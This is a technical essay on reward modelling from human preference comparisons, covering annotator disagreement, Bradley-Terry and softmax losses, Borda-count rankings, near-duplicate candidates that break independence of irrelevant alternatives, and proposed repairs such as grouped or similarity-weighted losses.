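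Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, note that the pairwise loss may have no minimum and add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. The penalty stops the reward gap from growing without limit but doesn't remove the error. For one label on one pair, λ = 0.1 gives a gap of about 2.1, so the predicted probability that B wins is still 89%. With λ = 0.01, the gap is 3.9 and the probability is 98%.

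In practice, training for a single epoch limits the gap, and so do shared weights, since answers like A win on other prompts. But some false confidence remains. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and looked at pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The answer each model scored higher got an average win probability of 66% from a model trained on the majority label, 58% from a model trained on every individual label, and 76% from Skywork, a large public reward model. The lowest possible value is 50%, because the higher-scoring answer can't have less than an even chance of winning.

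### How often annotators agree

In the 2019 OpenAI study, the hired labellers agreed on four-way choices less often than the researchers, who agreed 60% of the time, but Ziegler and colleagues report the labellers' figures inconsistently. The main text says that the researchers agreed with the labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. A table in the appendix gives the same numbers as the agreement between pairs of labellers, and lists the agreement between a researcher and a labeller as 44% and 38%, each with an uncertainty of 5 points. The numbers in the main text probably come from the wrong row of the table.

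Disagreement between annotators limits how low the loss can go. If all annotators chose independently from the same distribution over four answers, with the three less popular answers equally likely, 38% agreement would mean that they picked the favourite roughly 56% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would then have a loss of about 1.17, compared with 1.39 for guessing. At 60% agreement, they would pick the favourite about 76% of the time, and the lowest possible loss would be about 0.81.

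Ziegler and colleagues partly blame the task. One summary may be accurate but repetitive and another fluent but incomplete, so an honest labeller has to weigh different faults each time. Quality control can also hide differences in taste. Scale AI tested its freelancers on questions where several trusted labellers had agreed, and removed those who did poorly. This catches careless workers, but it may also exclude careful people with unusual preferences.

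Recent figures for pairs are higher, as expected when guessing alone gives 50% agreement. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between human annotators on 300 prompts, above the 60–75% it cites for comparison. Language models used as annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which may reflect shared tendencies as much as accuracy.

People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they chose the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons the difference could be chance, but the random utility model predicts it, since errors overturn small gaps more easily. If every pair were equally clear, 68% would mean that a person picks their usual favourite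 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. The result also shows that the randomness can't come only from differences between annotators, because then each person would always repeat their choice.

However, much of the disagreement between people is not random error. *Diverging Preferences* counted the pairs on which annotators preferred different answers and at least one saw more than a slight difference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs from Nvidia. The researchers read samples of them to identify the causes, and a pair could have several. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. Unclear prompts were another common cause. For instance, when a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one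 answer described the server and the other acted as one.

People also differ in their values. In a study for Meta, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. For each prompt, they chose between a standard answer from a Llama model and three others written to vary along a dimension of values, such as secular versus traditional. Preferences centred on the balanced answers, but in every country a substantial share of people leaned clearly towards each combination of values.

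Such disagreement makes it harder for models to predict human judgements. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used 25 human labels per item and found that model ratings tracked human ratings much less closely on answers the annotators disagreed about. The paper suggests that models train mainly on examples where people agree.

### Averaging over different tastes

Suppose every annotator follows the softmax rule exactly, but half want brief answers and half want background. They choose among A, C and a compromise, E: "Canberra, home of Parliament since 1927." The strengths of A, E and C are 9, 3 and 1 for annotators who want brevity, and 1, 3 and 9 for those who want background.

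| Answer | Picks by people who want brevity | Picks by people who want background | All picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (brief) | 69% | 8% | 38% |
| E (compromise) | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| C | 8% | 69% | 38% |

A reward model trained on these three-way picks with the softmax loss gives A and C equal rewards and places E about 0.5 lower. If the same people compare the answers in pairs, those who want brevity prefer A to E 75% of the time and the others do so 25% of the time, so the average is 50%. The other two pairs also average 50%, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same reward.

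No single set of rewards fits both the pairwise and the n-way choices, so the average of two softmax populations is not a softmax. The guarantee that both kinds of data lead to the same rewards fails, even though every annotator follows the softmax rule. A developer who switches from pairs to sets of three would see the compromise fall behind, and might wrongly conclude that the annotators had changed their minds.

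The pairs also look exactly like data from people who don't care which answer they get. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is a general limit of asking each person for only one comparison, and that two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three, can reveal the mix of tastes under suitable conditions. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) also criticises current methods for assuming uniform preferences and relying on binary comparisons. But a standard reward model gives each answer only one score, so it can't represent two groups even when the data reveal them.

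### Borda count and hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues asked what such a model learns instead. They call anything that affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model hidden context, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they had. Their main theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between uniformly random pairs, a separate score for every answer, and the small penalty described above. Under these conditions, the learned rewards rank answers by their Borda count, which is the probability that an annotator prefers the answer to another one, averaged over the alternatives.

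Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the loss without the penalty. At the minimum, the gradient for each answer y is zero, which means that

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(annotators prefer y to z)

where z is a random opponent. The right side is the Borda count. The left side increases with r(y), and it is the same function of r(y) for every answer. So the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

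The theorem is about pairs, but the same argument works for the best-of-n loss. If the other n − 1 candidates are random draws from the base distribution, the loss ranks answers by how often annotators pick them from such sets. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. But in a large set, an answer must be somebody's favourite to win, so the softmax loss favours compromises such as E above less as n grows.

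Neither rule takes account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose that mentioning the grants leaves 80% of users 1 point worse off and the other 20% 10 points better off. The average user gains 1.2 points, but only 20% of comparisons favour the mention, so the reward model scores it 1.39 lower than leaving it out. If the developers could collect the point values and fit the reward model to them by regression, it would favour mentioning the grants.

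The ranking matches average utility if the variation in utility caused by hidden context has the same distribution for every answer, is independent between answers and meets a mild further condition. Otherwise the two can disagree, even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. No other method of learning from the comparisons can fix this in general, because some populations with different average utilities produce identical comparisons, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. Under Borda count, annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences.

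A simulation shows how large the error can be. The options were numbers a between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at a. An option at 0.8 or above was worth either 2a or 0, with equal probability, so its average value was still a. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count, which drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at a = 0.8. The option with the highest average value, a = 1, has the same Borda count as a = 0.45.

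Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which annotators judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. Almost any way of averaging the two goals would give an intermediate result, so this is evidence that hidden context matters, but not that the model combines the goals by Borda count in particular.

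They then trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of one number. Judging answers by the low end of that distribution reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% in the best case, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This did not require knowing which goal each annotator had followed.

### The case for getting only the order right

These objections concern the choice probabilities, which a developer may not need. Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (ICLR version, 2025) that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. If the learned reward is any increasing function of the true one, the answer with the highest score is still the best answer.

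Sun and colleagues first defend the Bradley-Terry model against a different worry, that reward modelling has too few comparisons. Ranking N players requires on the order of N log N comparisons, yet in reward modelling each answer typically appears in only one. The model can still work because it scores answers by their features. Sun and colleagues assume that a fixed embedding turns each prompt and answer into d numbers, that the true reward is a smooth function of those numbers, and that few comparisons have a nearly certain outcome. A suitably constrained neural network, trained close to the minimum of the loss, then predicts the choice probabilities with an error that shrinks to zero as the data grow. The predicted reward gaps also converge to the true ones over most of the embedding space. The bound on the error in a gap is looser where the choice is nearly certain, so they recommend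 comparing answers of fairly similar quality.

This proof assumes the Bradley-Terry model of the annotator, so it doesn't help if that model is wrong. The convergence it guarantees is also very slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the error in the probabilities shrinks with the amount of data n as n^(−k/(k + d)), where d is the number of features and k depends mainly on how smooth the reward is. With k = 4 and d = 1,000, halving the bound would take about 2²⁵¹ times as much data. Real reward models learn far faster, presumably because quality depends on far fewer than 1,000 features, but the theorem doesn't explain this.

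The argument about order assumes much less, only that annotators pick the better of any two answers more often than not, and do so more often when the gap between them is larger. Gumbel, Gaussian and many other error distributions satisfy this. The majority choice is then always the better answer, so a model that predicts the majority choice orders the answers correctly.

Sun and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect models, but in a typical case it requires the model to match 99% of the annotators' labels. If annotators agree with one another on 80% of pairs and all pairs are equally clear, even a perfect model would match only 89% of their labels. The general argument is more convincing than the bound, but it also assumes a single true order that the majority gets right. In the Pell Grant example, the majority favours the answer with the lower average benefit.

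If only the order matters, a simpler method may be enough. Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier on single answers to predict whether each one won or lost its comparison, and use its log-odds as the reward. The classifier estimates an answer's chance of beating a random opponent, which is Borda count again. They compared the two methods in over 12,000 runs with six base models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They simulated the annotator with an existing reward model and added random errors that made 5% to 38% of the labels wrong. They then used each trained model to pick the best of 500 answers, and measured the improvement with the same reward model that had simulated the annotator.

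The classifier generally did better than Bradley-Terry, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Comparing answers to different prompts also helped, mostly when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. The experiments support the claim that the exact form of the loss is not essential, but they can't test the assumption of shared tastes, because the simulated annotator was designed to have one reward for each answer.

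Ranking answers correctly is enough for best-of-n sampling, which these experiments used, but not for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. There, the size of the reward gaps also matters, because the best policy weights each answer by exp(r/β). Suppose A and B are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model scores B 0.5 higher because of a few chance picks. With β = 0.1, the best policy produces B about 148 times as often as A. In best-of-n sampling, the same error would only affect which of two equally good answers the user sees.

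## How similar candidates distort the learned reward

Suppose that 60% of annotators want a short answer to the question about Australia's capital and 40% want some background. The candidates are A ("Canberra."), B ("It's Canberra.") and C, which adds the background. Annotators who want a short answer split their picks evenly between A and B, while those who want background all pick C. C therefore wins most often, and a reward model trained with the softmax loss will score it highest, although most annotators would rather have A or B. The error arises because the softmax assumes IIA, which near-duplicates violate.

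### The assumption and a counterexample

Let P(i | S) be the probability that an annotator picks answer i from the set S. IIA holds if, for any answers i and j and any two sets S and T that contain both of them,

P(i | S) / P(j | S) = P(i | T) / P(j | T)

The softmax always satisfies this, because the odds are exp(r_i − r_j) in every set.

Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people are evenly divided between dogs and cats, "dog" and "cat" are each picked half the time when they are the only options. Adding "feline" doesn't change how many people prefer dogs, so "dog" should keep its half, and "cat" and "feline" should get a quarter each. The odds of "dog" against "cat" then rise from even to 2 to 1, which IIA rules out. A softmax with equal rewards for all three words instead predicts that the share of "dog"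 falls to a third. A reward model trained on picks from all three would put "dog" ln 2, or about 0.69, above "cat", even though people like both equally.

The softmax assumes that errors are independent across candidates, so adding a second copy of an answer raises the predicted probability that one of the two is chosen. This is wrong for "cat" and "feline", because a person who is inclined to choose one is equally inclined to choose the other, and adding the second word doesn't change the probability that one of them is chosen.

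### A majority preference that the loss reverses

Xu and colleagues work through a case with the same numbers as the Canberra example above. There are two types of answers and two types of people. Each person values every answer of the type they like at 1 and all other answers at 0, and picks at random among equally good ones. 60% of people like type 1, and every candidate set holds two type-1 answers and one type-2 answer. The type-1 answers then win 30% of the time each, and the type-2 answer wins 40% of the time. With enough data, the softmax loss matches these shares, so

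r₂ − r₁ = ln(0.4 / 0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29

and type 2 gets the higher score. If annotators see only one answer of each type, the shares are 60% and 40%, and type 1 comes out ahead by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. The people and their tastes are the same in both cases.

The distortion doesn't depend on how people choose between the two type-1 answers. If everyone who wants a short answer clicks A because it comes first, the shares are 60% for A, 0% for B and 40% for C. A model with a free score for each answer would get A right and B badly wrong. But a neural network represents A and B in nearly the same way, so it gives them nearly the same score, and the best common score is again ln(4/3) below C.

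The people in this example are unusually rigid, since they never pick an answer of the other type. Suppose instead that each person follows the softmax rule, with a strength of 9 for answers of the type they like and 1 for the rest. Type 1 then wins 58% of pairs. In the set of three, the type-2 answer gets 36% of the picks and each type-1 answer gets 32%. The learned reward still wrongly ranks the type-2 answer first, but the gap in reward shrinks from 0.29 to 0.11.

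### How crowded the set has to be

Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's probability is often concentrated around a few ways of answering, so samples for one prompt tend to include several paraphrases of the same answer. The number of variants of an answer depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what people want.

Xu and colleagues' Proposition 4 describes when this is enough to reverse the order. Each candidate set consists of n independent draws from the base distribution, and a share ζ of all draws is type 1. A share p of people likes type 1. The reward model has one score for each type, and the starting model is equally likely to write any answer within a type. If n is at least 3 and

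p < F(ζ), where F(ζ) = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ)

then, as the data grow without limit, the trained policy stops writing type-1 answers altogether.

F(ζ) is the average share of type-1 answers in the sets that contain both types. Sets with only one type don't affect the gap between the two scores. In the mixed sets, a model that scored both types equally would predict that type 1 wins in proportion to its share of the candidates. If type 1 wins less often than that, the gradient pushes its score down. A type's score therefore depends on how often it wins relative to how often it appears, so a type that wins often can still get the lower score if it makes up an even larger share of the candidates.

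When 80% of samples are type 1, the threshold F is 0.60 for sets of three, 0.663 for sets of four and 0.769 for sets of nine, and it approaches 0.8 as the sets get larger. In sets of four, type 1 would get the lower score even if 65% of people preferred it. For pairs, F is 0.5 whatever the value of ζ, so the type that most people prefer always gets the higher score.

Xu and colleagues simulated this with p = 0.6 and ζ = 0.8. Policies trained on pairs consistently wrote type-1 answers once there were enough data, while policies trained on larger sets consistently wrote type-2 answers. However, the proposition's strict condition holds only for four or more candidates. With three, the threshold is exactly 0.60, the same as p, so the two types should tie with unlimited data.

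Whether type 1 disappears completely also depends on how the policy's objective is defined. The paper multiplies the reward by the number of records but keeps the penalty for leaving the starting model fixed, so the penalty matters less as the data grow. Under the more usual objective, with a fixed β per unit of reward, the damage depends on β. In sets of four with the paper's numbers, the loss puts the reward for type 2 about 0.30 above that for type 1. With β = 1, the best policy writes type 1 75% of the time, down from 80% in the starting model. With β = 0.1, it writes type 1 only 17% of the time, while the correct gap from pairs would have raised that share to more than 99%.

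Training the policy directly with DPO doesn't avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues prove that DPO gives the same policy here as the two-step procedure, so it fails under the same condition.

### The experiment with a language model

They then tested the effect on a reward model built from PaLM 2 XXS, one of Google's language models, using the question about Oppenheimer and the Nobel Prize. They drew 200 answers each from GPT-4 and the terser GPT-3.5, and set half of each model's answers aside for testing. One training set had 800 pairs, with one answer from each model, and the other had 800 groups of four, with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 also served as the annotator. They told it to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer in 30% of cases, and as someone who wanted to learn more in the other 70%.

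GPT-4's answers won about 70% of the time in both formats, so the simulated annotators did treat the three longer answers roughly as one option. On 1,000 new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs matched the annotator's choice about 70% of the time and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. But the model trained on sets of four matched it less than 50% of the time, worse than chance, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher. The reward model results are averages over three training runs.

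The result fits the theory. In a set of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, each GPT-4 answer wins about 23% of the time and the GPT-3.5 answer wins 30%, so the softmax loss should put GPT-3.5 ahead by ln(9/7), or about 0.25. With only two GPT-4 answers, the shares would be 35%, 35% and 30%, and GPT-4 would correctly rank higher, so the reversal depended on having three similar answers.

Xu and colleagues explain the failure with an annotator who picks a concise answer over a single informative one with probability 2/5. IIA keeps the odds at 2 to 3 against each informative answer, so two more of them would lower the concise answer's share to 2/11. An annotator who is indifferent between the informative answers would still pick the concise one with probability 2/5. (The paper prints a different figure for the IIA case, apparently by mistake.)

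The experiment provides limited evidence about practice. The researchers report results for one prompt and say that others led to similar results. They fixed the mixture of tastes and the three-to-one composition in advance, and both were suited to producing the effect. No people took part. The experiment shows that a neural network trained in the standard way makes the error when the conditions for it are present, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary candidate sets meet those conditions.

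Simulated annotators can also break IIA for reasons unrelated to near-duplicates. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) put survey questions to language models and found that removing one answer option changed the odds between the others. Asked how important family is, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without the option "not at all important", which had received almost no probability, the figures might be 75% and 15%. No random utility model allows the drop from 84% to 75%, even with correlated errors, because removing an option can't make any remaining option less likely to be chosen. The constant 70% in Xu and colleagues' experiment suggests that this was not a large problem there, but a test with human annotators would be much more convincing.

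### Repairs tested on the same numbers

Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer could convert each pick into several pairwise choices, but they leave other repairs to future work. The calculations in the table, which are not from their paper, apply several treatments to the case above, where 60% of people like type 1 and each set has two type-1 answers and one type-2 answer. For the rankings, people put the type they like first and order answers of the same type at random.

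| Data and method | Learned odds, type 1 to type 2 | Lead of type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer of each type | 3 to 2 | 0.41 |
| Best of three, softmax loss | 3 to 4 | −0.29 |
| Best of three, winner paired with each loser | 3 to 4 | −0.29 |
| Best of three, picks counted by group | 3 to 2 | 0.41 |
| Full rankings, split into all pairs | 3 to 2 | 0.41 |
| Full rankings, Plackett-Luce likelihood | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |

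Pairing the winner with each loser, as Xu and colleagues suggest, does not reduce the bias. A person who likes type 1 picks one of its two answers, which gives one pair in which type 1 beats type 2. A person who likes type 2 gives two pairs in which type 2 beats type 1. On average, each person asked adds 0.6 wins for type 1 and 0.8 for type 2. Splitting a pick into pairs is harmless when annotators follow the softmax rule, but it can't correct for departures from that rule.

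Full rankings do better because they also show where the near-duplicate placed. Someone who likes type 1 ranks both of its answers above the type-2 answer, giving type 1 two pairwise wins. Type 1 then has 1.2 wins to type 2's 0.8, so the odds are correct.

Fitting the Plackett-Luce likelihood to the same rankings puts the two types in the right order but exaggerates the gap between their rewards. A ranking from someone who likes type 1 has two stages in which a type-1 answer beats the type-2 answer. A ranking from someone who likes type 2 has only one informative stage, because after the type-2 answer wins, only the two type-1 answers remain. The bias favours the crowded type, the opposite of what happens with single picks. It can also reverse a close preference, since type 1 would still get the higher reward if only 47% of people liked it.

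Counting each pick as a vote for a group of equivalent answers removes the bias completely. Let m_h be the average of exp(r) over the candidates in group h, and let g be the group that contains the chosen answer. The loss is then

L = −log( m_g / Σ_h m_h )

and it matches the 60% and 40% exactly. It's important to use the average in this formula. A developer might instead mark both type-1 answers as correct whenever either wins, and add up their softmax probabilities. That changes the target, but the denominator still counts type 1 twice, and the learned odds are again 3 to 4.

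This repair requires knowing which answers belong together. A developer could group answers whose embeddings are close, or ask a language model whether two answers make the same point. A method that mistakenly grouped "Canberra." with "Sydney." because both are a single place name would raise the score of "Sydney." whenever "Canberra." won.

Removing near-duplicates before the annotator sees the set can be simpler. The example then becomes a choice between one type-1 and one type-2 answer, so the ordinary loss works, and the annotator has less to read. The developer still has to recognise near-duplicates, but a mistake only loses one candidate instead of creating a false label, as a mistaken grouping would.

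### Choice models that allow for similarity

Instead of putting answers into strict groups, a developer can use a choice model with degrees of similarity. Economists have nested logit models for this, and *Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (2016) cites work on them from 1990. A nested model divides the candidates into nests of similar ones and splits the choice into two probabilities, one for the nest and one for the candidate within it:

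P(nest g) ∝ ( Σ_{k in g} exp(r_k / τ) )^τ

P(i | nest g) = exp(r_i / τ) / Σ_{k in g} exp(r_k / τ)

The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when an annotator's errors on candidates in the same nest are more alike. With τ = 1, the model is the ordinary softmax. As τ approaches 0, the model comes closer to treating a nest of equally good answers as a single answer.

For the two type-1 answers, the first formula multiplies the nest's strength by 2^τ, so the learned lead of type 1 is ln(3/2) − τ ln 2. This lead falls from 0.41 at τ = 0 to −0.29 at τ = 1, and the order is correct as long as τ is below about 0.585. A rough allowance for similarity may therefore be enough to prevent a reversal. Unlike the loss that counts votes by group, a nested model also learns from the choice within the nest. If "Sydney." were grouped with "Canberra." by mistake, repeatedly losing to it would lower the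 score of "Sydney."

Estimating τ requires candidate sets with different numbers of near-duplicates. If every set contains two type-1 answers and one type-2 answer, every value of τ fits the data equally well, because a change in the reward gap can offset any change in τ.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) drops IIA by using a probit model instead of nests. In this model, the values that people attach to the answers follow a joint normal distribution, and the correlations between these values represent how similar the answers are. The paper proves that no number of pairwise comparisons is enough to determine the correlations, so it uses choices of the best of three answers instead.

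The example above shows why a third answer helps to detect correlated errors. Two equally good type-1 answers split their comparisons evenly, and each beats the type-2 answer 60% of the time. Independent errors fit these win rates just as well as perfectly correlated ones. When all three answers are in one set, independent Gumbel errors would give the type-2 answer 25% of the picks, while perfectly correlated errors for the two type-1 answers would give it 40%. The same three-way picks that distort the reward learned with the softmax loss could therefore be used to test whether its independence assumption is wrong.

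### Why pairs are not always safe

Pairs protect against near-duplicates in Xu and colleagues' example because it has only two types of answers. Their paper also describes inclusive learning, a method that fails with pairs. It trains a policy to reflect the variety in people's preferences, and uses the log-probability of each answer under the policy as its reward. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer type 1. Leaving aside the penalty, the method makes each type-1 answer 1.5 times as likely as each type-2 answer. If there are ten possible answers of each type, the policy writes a type-1 answer 60% of the time, as intended. If type 1 still has ten answers but type 2 has 100 equivalent phrasings, type 1's share falls to 15/115, or 13%.

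Xu and colleagues suggest that inclusive learning would therefore favour ideas that take many words to express, since these have more equivalent phrasings. They did not test this on a real language model. They also prove that sequence likelihood calibration, another method that trains directly on the policy's probabilities, fails in a similar way. DPO with pairs avoids this failure because it measures an answer's probability relative to the starting model, whose probabilities already reflect the number of phrasings.

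Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward models can also fail with pairs once there are three kinds of answers. In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate does not change the outcome. They extend this idea to near copies, because generated answers are rarely exact copies. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of answers and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a new answer within ε of an existing one meets two conditions. The two answers get rewards within δ of each other, and no existing answer's reward changes by more than δ. The requirement applies when the observed win rates equal the true ones, because with less data a near-duplicate can add real information.

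Their counterexample has three answers, X, Y and Z, and three groups of people who each follow the Bradley-Terry model. The groups rank the answers X > Y > Z (40% of people), Z > X > Y (30%) and Y > Z > X (30%), and each group's first, second and third choices have strengths of 100, 10 and 1. Overall, X beats Y 64% of the time, Y beats Z 64% of the time, and Z beats X 55% of the time. No single set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, so the loss ranks the answers by Borda count, the average win rate over all opponents. The table shows these averages before and after adding an exact copy of Z, counting an answer's comparison with itself as half a win.

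| Answer | Average win rate with X, Y and Z | With an added copy of Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.530 | 0.510 |
| Y | 0.500 | 0.535 |
| Z | 0.470 | 0.478 |

X has the highest reward at first, but Y overtakes it when a copy of Z is added, even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. Y usually beats Z and X usually loses to it, so a second Z helps Y and hurts X. The gaps are small, with X about 0.12 ahead of Y before the copy is added and about 0.10 behind afterwards. But in reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, this shift would change the odds between X and Y by a factor of about 9.

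If all annotators followed a single Bradley-Terry model, the copy would make no difference in pairwise comparisons, since the true rewards would fit every pair exactly. Near-duplicates distort the rewards learned from pairs only when people disagree in ways that one set of rewards can't represent. With best-of-n choices, two types of people and an extra copy are enough to distort the learned rewards.

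### Weighting answers by how unusual they are

Procaccia and colleagues repair the loss for pairs by giving less weight to answers in crowded regions. They represent each answer as a point in a space, such as the space of embeddings. The weight w(y) is the share of that space that lies closer to y than to any other answer in the data. If p(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, the weighted loss is

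L = −Σ_{y, z} w(y) w(z) p(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ_y w(y) r(y)²

The last term is a weighted form of Siththaranjan and colleagues' penalty. If all weights are equal, this is the usual penalised loss up to a scale factor.

In the example, suppose X, Y and Z each start with a third of the weight. An exact copy of Z then takes half of Z's share, so Z and its copy together count as much as Z did alone. The weighted average win rates stay at 0.530 for X and 0.500 for Y, and X remains ahead.

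Near-duplicates split the weight less exactly. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, answers at three corners of a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth answer is added 0.1 away from one of the corners weighted 0.375, it gets a weight of 0.395 and its neighbour's weight falls to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, a little more than the neighbour had alone, and the other two corners drop from 0.375 and 0.25 to 0.34 and 0.24.

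The weighted method is provably robust to approximate clones if each annotator's rewards for two answers differ at most in proportion to the distance between them. The bound on how much adding a clone changes the learned rewards scales with the square root of its distance from the original, so a clone four times closer halves the bound. The proof assumes enough comparisons between every pair of answers to know the true win rates, but in real preference data an answer often appears in only one comparison.

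In a small experiment closer to real data, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food, and play three kinds of annotator whose tastes formed the same cycle as in the counterexample. They generated 1,000 comparisons from these topics, then another 1,000 after adding a fourth topic, "restaurants", that largely duplicates food. A neural network trained with the standard loss gave romance the highest average reward on the original data and art the highest on the data with restaurants. With the weighted loss, the averages for the original three topics hardly changed.

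The theory predicts this result, but the experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators whose tastes were chosen to form a cycle. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how common such clones are, and that answers to a plain request to describe Paris might not divide so sharply by topic. To get more comparisons per option, they suggest first clustering answers that share features and treating each cluster as one alternative.

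The guarantee depends on which answers count as close, and Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide this by choosing the embedding, the distance measure and the reference space. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem may differ in one digit and have almost identical embeddings, yet annotators value them very differently. This breaks the theorem's assumption, and the weighting then discounts both solutions as if one were redundant. The weights also ignore how likely an answer is, so a bizarre answer alone in a large empty region gets a heavy weight even if the policy would almost never write it. For the Paris experiment, Procaccia and colleagues used the unit cube in the embedding space as the reference space and report similar results with other choices, which is reassuring only for that experiment.

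Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe, could also train the policy without a reward model. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. For a fixed set of answers and without a penalty, the solution is a random mixture called a maximal lottery. In the counterexample, it gives X and Z about 42.5% each and Y about 15%. An exact copy of Z may share Z's 42.5%, but it doesn't change the probabilities of X and Y. Language models usually produce approximate clones, which can still change the mixture however close they are to the original.

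## How the candidate set shapes what is learned

The source of the candidate answers also affects the learned reward, even when none of them are near-duplicates. Some developers label answers without comparing them, by taking the winners from one source and the losers from another, such as a strong and a weak language model, or one model with a good and a bad prompt. Training on such data still produces a definite reward, but that reward reflects how the two sources differ, and it tracks quality only if quality is one of the differences.

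### Rewards as a ratio of two densities

Let p₊(y | x) be the probability that the source of the winners gives answer y to prompt x, and p₋(y | x) the same probability for the source of the losers. Among the records that contain both y and another answer z, y wins in proportion to p₊(y | x) p₋(z | x), and z wins in proportion to p₊(z | x) p₋(y | x). The odds in favour of y are therefore

[ p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ] ÷ [ p₊(z | x) / p₋(z | x) ]

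The Bradley-Terry model gives odds of exp(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), and the two agree exactly if

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ) + c(x)

where c(x) is the free constant for each prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training recovers this reward, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The winner and the loser must be independent of each other once the prompt is fixed.

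The same result for sets of n answers is older. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, used the softmax loss, which they called InfoNCE, to train models of speech, images and text without human labels. One candidate comes from p₊, the other n − 1 come from p₋, and the model has to find the odd one out. If that is candidate i, the set has a probability of p₊(y_i | x) times the product of p₋ over all the others. Dividing by the product of p₋ over the whole set leaves only the ratio for candidate i, so

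P(candidate i is the odd one out) = [ p₊(y_i | x) / p₋(y_i | x) ] / Σ_j [ p₊(y_j | x) / p₋(y_j | x) ]

This is a softmax over the log ratios for any n, so adding more rejected answers from the same source doesn't change the best-fitting reward.

The loss doesn't determine the constant here either. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) writes it as a term that depends only on the context, which in our case is the prompt. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) notes that the scores therefore can't replace the true ratio in formulas that need its absolute size, and proposes a modified loss that fixes the constant.

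If annotators instead pick from a shared set by the softmax rule, the loss recovers the latent rewards, and the base distribution affects only how much data is needed. Between these two ideal cases, there may be no reward that fits every pair. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the closest fit, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data. Errors on pairs that the developer's sampling rarely produces add little to the loss, so the reward model can be badly wrong about them.

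### Learning who wrote the answer

Suppose a developer trains a reward model for the Canberra question, taking the winning answers from people and the losing answers from a language model. The table gives each answer's share in each source and the resulting reward.

| Answer | People | Model | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 70% | 19% | 1.30 |
| Canberra, with background | 20% | 80% | −1.39 |
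| "Sydney." | 10% | 1% | 2.30 |

The reward model has learned to recognise human writing. It gives the wrong answer the highest reward because people make this mistake ten times as often as the model does, so the mistake is the best evidence in this case that a person wrote the answer.

Such a reward can still be useful. If the developer trains the same language model on it with β = 1, the best policy multiplies each of the model's probabilities by the ratio, which gives exactly the distribution of the human answers. This policy outputs "Sydney." 10% of the time. With β = 0.1, the best policy outputs it more than 99% of the time.

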